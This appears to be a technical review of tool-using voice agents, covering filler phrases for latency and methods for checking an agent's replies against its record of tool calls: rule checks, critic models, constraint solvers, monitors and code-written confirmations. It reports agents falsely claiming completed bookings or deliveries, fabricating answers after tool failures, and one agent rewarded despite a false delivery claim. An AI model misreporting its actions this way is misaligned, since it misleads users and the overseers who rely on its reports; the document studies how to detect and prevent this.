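Many voice agents cover the delay with a filler phrase such as "let me check". In the phone study, GPT-Live's first sound came about 0.3 s before its actual response, mainly because of fillers. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) for 4 s as the point at which delays start to spoil the experience. The median waits in the phone study were all shorter than that, but each system took longer for at least one response in twenty, so a filler would sometimes be useful.

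Evidence on how users react to fillers is mixed. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) describes one experiment in which any filler made the wait more acceptable, and fillers that fit the context also made the agent seem more competent. It describes another in which voice agents that used fillers seemed less intelligent. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* suggests that the type of filler may explain such differences, because simple fillers can make a robot seem less intelligent, while more elaborate ones, such as "let me think" with a matching gesture, do not.

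An agent that says "Let me check" also commits to making the call in the same turn. If it doesn't, the user is waiting for a check that isn't happening.

The simplest way to produce the filler is to ask for it in the prompt, but a developer reported in *Anybody succeeding in making Gemini say something before calling functions?*, a thread on Google's forum, that Gemini often called the function first and wrote the filler afterwards. Another participant suggested adding a progress_update tool, which the model calls alongside the real tool, passing the message for the user as its argument. This may produce the filler more reliably, but the model can still call progress_update without the real tool.

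Some systems use a second model for the filler. In *Thinking While Speaking* (2025), a fast "Talker" speaks while a slower "Reasoner" works out the answer and sends information to the Talker. Only the Talker addresses the user, partly because repeated revisions and inconsistencies in speech reduce people's trust. The user hears a response quickly, but the Talker has to avoid committing the agent to anything before the Reasoner has decided.

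*NemotronLabs VoiceChat* ties the filler to the tool call instead. The developer writes a message for each tool, and the agent speaks it as soon as the model generates the text that triggers the call. The developer can write a longer message for a slow tool and omit it for a fast one. The agent therefore says "let me check" only after it has started to check.

The same method would also work for a single-pass output that puts the action first. In the worked example, the application might know the tool's name after ten tokens and could start the message at 0.425 s instead of waiting for the model's own reply at 0.8 s. The call is still incomplete at that point and could prove invalid, so "One moment, please" would be a safer message than "I'm setting your reminder now".

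## Checking the reply against the record of tool calls

The application that runs an agent's tools can record every call, its arguments and its result. Whatever design produced the output, software can then compare the reply with this record, ideally before the user receives it. Four rules cover most say-do mismatches:

- If the reply claims that an action is done, the record must contain a successful call that did it.
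- If the reply promises an action, the record must contain a call that will carry it out.
- Any amount, date or time in the reply must equal the value in the call or its result.
- If the reply refuses an action, the record must not contain a call that does it.

A rule can also start from an action and check whether the agent mentioned it to the user. *CRAB-Bench* (2026), a travel-booking benchmark, requires an agent to mention a flight or hotel to the user before booking it. A similar rule would catch some unmentioned actions.

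### A bus booking

Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, give the example of a user who wants a bus from Vancouver to Seattle and asks the agent to book the 6:40 departure. With shortened field names, the record of the call looks like this:

```json
{"tool": "BookBus",
 "arguments": {"from": "Vancouver", "to": "Seattle",
               "date": "2019-03-12", "time": "06:40",
               "travelers": 1},
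 "result": {"status": "confirmed", "booking_id": "12345"}}
```

The table shows how the rules apply to this record and to two others, one with no call and one where the tool returned an error.

| Record | Reply | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Booking confirmed | "Your 6:40 bus is booked." | Pass |
| Booking confirmed | "Your 8:10 bus is booked." | Fail: the times differ |
| Booking confirmed | "I can't book buses." | Fail: a call did the refused thing |
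| No call | "Your 6:40 bus is booked." | Fail: no successful call |
| No call | "I'll book the 6:40 now." | Fail: no call to keep the promise |
| Error: sold out | "Your 6:40 bus is booked." | Fail: the call did not succeed |
| Error: sold out | "I couldn't book the 6:40. It's sold out." | Pass |

The last reply looks like a refusal alongside a matching call, so the refusal rule should ignore calls that clearly failed. A booking can succeed even if the call times out, so after a timeout the application should look up the booking before the agent reports success or failure.

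The software also has to decide how far back in the record to search. If the user later asks "So I'm booked?", the call that supports a truthful "yes" is in an earlier turn. But if the user asks for another ticket and the agent claims to have bought it, the original call shouldn't count as evidence for the new claim.

Checking only the final state, as ThinkingBox does for most tasks, can miss a false claim that later comes true. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which a tool rejected the same delivery. One agent admitted the failure and the other claimed to have delivered the files. Both later completed the delivery by another route and received full reward.

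Even a record of a successful call may not confirm that the reply is true, because a service can accept a request before the change takes effect. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), a policy that monitored only calls and service health gave false positives in 14 of 56 healthy runs and 47 of 56 runs with faults.

Agents that book through a website leave a less useful record, since a click isn't labelled as a booking. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes an agent that reported a completed flight booking and added both flights to the user's calendar as confirmed, without verifying the confirmation. Software could use the record to verify that the calendar entries were made, but not that the flights were booked.

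### Recognising claims in the reply

Software can easily compare two times once it has identified "6:40" as the time of a booking the agent claims to have made, but extracting that claim from free text is harder. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses code to check whether a tool ran and which arguments it received, but sends claims that need interpretation to a model.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the application creates a signed receipt for each tool call, using a key the model doesn't have. After its reply, the model lists each claim with its source and the receipt that supports it, and code checks the claims against the receipts. In a test with 1,800 responses, this method detected 91% of inserted errors, flagged 4% of correct responses, and added about 12 ms of latency.

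Those results may not carry over to ordinary conversation. Basu fabricated tool calls by inserting call identifiers that didn't exist, which code can easily check, but a reply like "Your bus is booked" contains no identifier. Models also left out the labels in roughly 8% to 15% of responses, and the system then treated everything in the response as unsupported.

When mismatches are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 20 replies in 1,000 contain a false claim. With the same error rates, the software would flag about 18 of them, along with 39 of the 980 correct replies, so about two thirds of the flagged replies would be correct. That many false alarms is tolerable if a flag only triggers a second check, but not if it blocks the reply.

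Giving the whole conversation to a language model and asking whether the agent succeeded is a poor substitute for these rules. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judge models on customer-service conversations, including some in which the agent falsely claimed to have finished. No judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled the judges. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 and ran about 3,300 times faster, but it learns which wording tends to accompany failure and doesn't check whether a refund exists. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose conversations for further review.

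### Sending a reply back for correction

ToolCritic is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that Hamad and colleagues trained to find eight kinds of tool-use error, including confirming an action without calling the tool and contradicting a tool's result. ToolCritic checks every response before the user receives it. If it finds an error, it sends an explanation to the main model, which revises the response once, with no check on the revision.

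The researchers trained it on booking and search dialogues into which another model had inserted errors. On similar synthetic dialogues, it found about 90% of the errors, and about 80% of its error reports were correct. They then tested it on real mistakes by three assistants. The success rate below is the share of dialogues in which the assistant made all the necessary tool calls and took no unnecessary action.

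| Assistant | No feedback | Reviewing its own response | ToolCritic feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2% | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4% | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 3.9% | 10.2% |

Llama's results varied so much between the two repetitions that its gain is uncertain. All three assistants are old models. The scores measure tool calls, so they don't show how many false confirmations the feedback removed. ToolCritic adds one model run per turn, plus another pass by the assistant whenever it flags an error. It also needs training data for the agent's own tools, because Hamad and colleagues didn't design it to work with unfamiliar ones.

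*Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) uses a constraint solver instead of a trained critic to check task-oriented dialogues (TODs), such as restaurant searches. The software makes a variable for each detail in a conversation, such as a cuisine, an area or a number of restaurants. Six types of rule limit which values the variables can take together. One requires a stated number of restaurants to equal the number in the database, and another requires repeated references to the same detail to agree.

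Suppose the database lists two Spanish restaurants and one Lebanese. An agent breaks the counting rule if it reports three Spanish restaurants, and the agreement rule if it recommends the Lebanese one to a user who asked for Spanish food. The solver finds the combinations of values that satisfy every rule. If the conversation matches none of them, the solver identifies the smallest correction but doesn't write a new reply.

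The researchers tested this on 108 dialogues. They had made half of them inconsistent by changing details at random, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the details | What the solver checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's annotations | Whole dialogue | 91.6% |
| The dataset's annotations | Each turn separately | 79.0% |
| Extracted by GPT-4o | Whole dialogue | 75.9% |

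A deployed agent has no ready-made annotations, so 75.9% is the more realistic figure. Labruna and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to extraction errors. Even the higher figure may be too high, because they used the solver, together with manual inspection, to remove faulty dialogues before the test. They may also have removed dialogues that the solver would have wrongly flagged.

The extraction takes two GPT-4o requests per turn, and the paper doesn't report how long the whole check takes. The rules compare the conversation with a database of restaurants, not with tool calls, so they would miss a reply that says "I've booked your table" when no booking was made. A developer could add the record of calls to the facts the rules check against, but the software would still have to recognise the claim in the reply.

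### Monitoring answers after a tool fails

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately made tools fail while four agents worked with files, databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The researchers then added a monitor, which checks the final answer in stages:

1. Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If none appears there, it rejects the answer.
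2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For totals, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the retrieved data. This happens before any rejection in stage 1, because a correct total may not appear in the results.
4. A language model checks the remaining answers, but only for whether the agent answered a different question.

The agent can revise its answer once after a rejection. If an error appears during the task, the monitor's language model also starts reviewing each step and can send the agent advice.

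| Setup | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Monitor without stage 4 | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Honesty instruction only | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% |

The full monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's 11 steps, mostly to review steps during the task. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. The honesty instruction, one short clause in the prompt, reduced fabrication about as much as the monitor did without stage 4. The monitor's clearer advantage is that it also helped agents reach correct answers.

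Checking the reply against the record of tool calls did little when a tool returned incomplete data without an error, reducing fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one such run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The total matched the rows it had received, so repeating the calculation wouldn't expose the problem.

An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. This result and the poor results of Advani's judges suggest that code should do as much of the checking as possible and a model should answer only narrow questions.

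### Keeping tool results out of the model

An agent can also make errors while copying a result into its reply. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Hoang measured this in a deployed travel agent. The model had to present lists of real flights in one of three formats: a Markdown table, a block of JSON, or output constrained by a schema. With 50 queries in each format, the average field fidelity (the share of values that match the source) was between 0.87 and 0.89, so the schema made no clear difference to accuracy. A table with missing rows scores zero, so these averages don't mean that 11% to 13% of the displayed values were wrong.

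The formats' results differed only on the longest lists of flights. On those lists, only the schema format still worked, but it took 1.5 times as long.

Hoang also tested a design in which the application sends the tool's flight records directly to the user's screen, in separate messages alongside the model's text. Responses arrived 3.8 times faster than with Markdown. Fidelity was 100% because the model never generates the displayed fares and times, so it can't change them or leave out a row.

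*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) extended the test to whole conversations, in which users narrow a list with requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one design, the model rewrote the table after each request. In the other, it only chose the filter settings, and ordinary code applied them to the stored flights.

| | Model rewrites the table | Code filters and displays it |
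|---|---|---|
| Turns fully correct | 45.7% | 92.3% |
| Average time per turn | 31.7 s | 4.9 s |
| Correct with 5 flights | 83% | 100% |
| Correct with 100 flights | 6% | 100% |

The top two rows come from 24 varied conversations, and the bottom two from a separate test that changed only the number of flights. In the tests of table size, most of the rewritten tables that failed contained real flights, but the wrong set of them. For example, the model listed 55 of 74 flights and then filtered that incomplete list on the next turn. When code did the filtering, 22 of the 26 errors came from the model choosing the wrong filter.

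Hoang works for AwardWise, the company that runs this agent, and the tests cover only flights. The designs also differ in how they store the data between turns, so the 46.6-point gap isn't due to copying alone.

Sending the records directly to the screen ensures that the displayed data matches the tool's result. But the model can still write "I've booked the cheapest one" beside an accurate table when it hasn't booked anything.

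### Confirmations written by code

A developer can apply the same idea to claims of completion by having code write them. For the bus booking, the application could fill in this template, but only if the tool's status is "confirmed":

```text
Your {time} bus from {from} to {to} on {date} is booked.
Your booking number is {booking_id}.
```

The message can't appear without a successful call, and the application can produce it without running the model again. In the earlier timing example, that saves the 0.3 s the model takes to process the tool's result. But this tool returns only a status and a booking number, so the departure time in the message has to come from the call's arguments. If the bus company moved the passenger to another departure, the message would give the wrong time. The application could avoid this by retrieving the finished booking and filling in the template from that.

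Templates make conversation less flexible. If a user says "Book the 6:40, and can I bring my bike?", the template covers only the booking. The model can answer the question about the bike, but it might also add its own claim about the booking, so the developer still needs to check the reply or instruct the model to leave outcomes to the template. Developers also have to write versions for errors, timeouts and each language, and frequent users will notice the repetition. The effort is easier to justify for payments, bookings and deletions than for looking up the weather.

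### Preventing mismatches or detecting them

Generating the reply and the call together should make some mismatches less likely, while a later check can find some that remain.

| Problem | Generating both together | Checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Promise with no call | Should make it less likely | Finds it if the software recognises the promise |
| "Booked" before the tool has run | Does not prevent it | Finds it |
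| Reply in a later pass reports success after an error | Has no effect on the later pass | Finds it if the tool marked the error |
| Reply and call both give the wrong date | Does not prevent it | Misses it unless the software also checks the user's request |
| Tool returns incomplete data | Does not prevent it | Usually misses it |

A check can also lead to a correct action, unlike the detect-and-rewrite fix in the reminder benchmark. If the reply promises an action that the model didn't take, the application can send that promise back to the model with its tools available so that it can take the action.

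A check that runs after the tool call can't prevent a wrong action. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a model that reviewed the last few messages of a shop's customer-service agent. It rejected 61% of the failed tasks and 17% of the correct ones, for less than one cent per conversation. But refunds and cancellations the agent had already made stayed in place. For actions that are hard to reverse, software should check the arguments before running the call.

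Generating the reply and the call together adds no extra pass, but checking the reply can delay its first word even if the check takes only 12 ms, because the application has to hold the reply back until it can be checked. In the earlier timing example, waiting for the whole output delays the first word of a reply-first design from 0.3 s to about 1.55 s. A rejected reply needs another pass, which delays the first word to about 2.6 s. If the action comes first, the application already has the call and can check the reply one sentence at a time, so a 15-token opening sentence would be ready at about 1 s.

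An application can replace text on a screen (though the user may already have read it), but it can't take back speech. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice Agents* describes a chained design in which the application generates speech only after the workflow has approved the text. With OpenAI's live speech models, checks run on the transcript while the reply is already on its way to the user, and can cut it off, according to *음성 에이전트 구축*, the Korean edition of the company's guide to building voice agents. If the caller has already heard "Your bus is booked", the agent can only correct itself aloud.

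When a caller interrupts, the record can also contain more of the reply than the caller heard, as happened in the freight negotiations. An example from Pydantic, which makes software for building agents, measures how much audio has played and shortens the transcript to match. The model's next action then depends on what the caller heard, and a check can use the same transcript.
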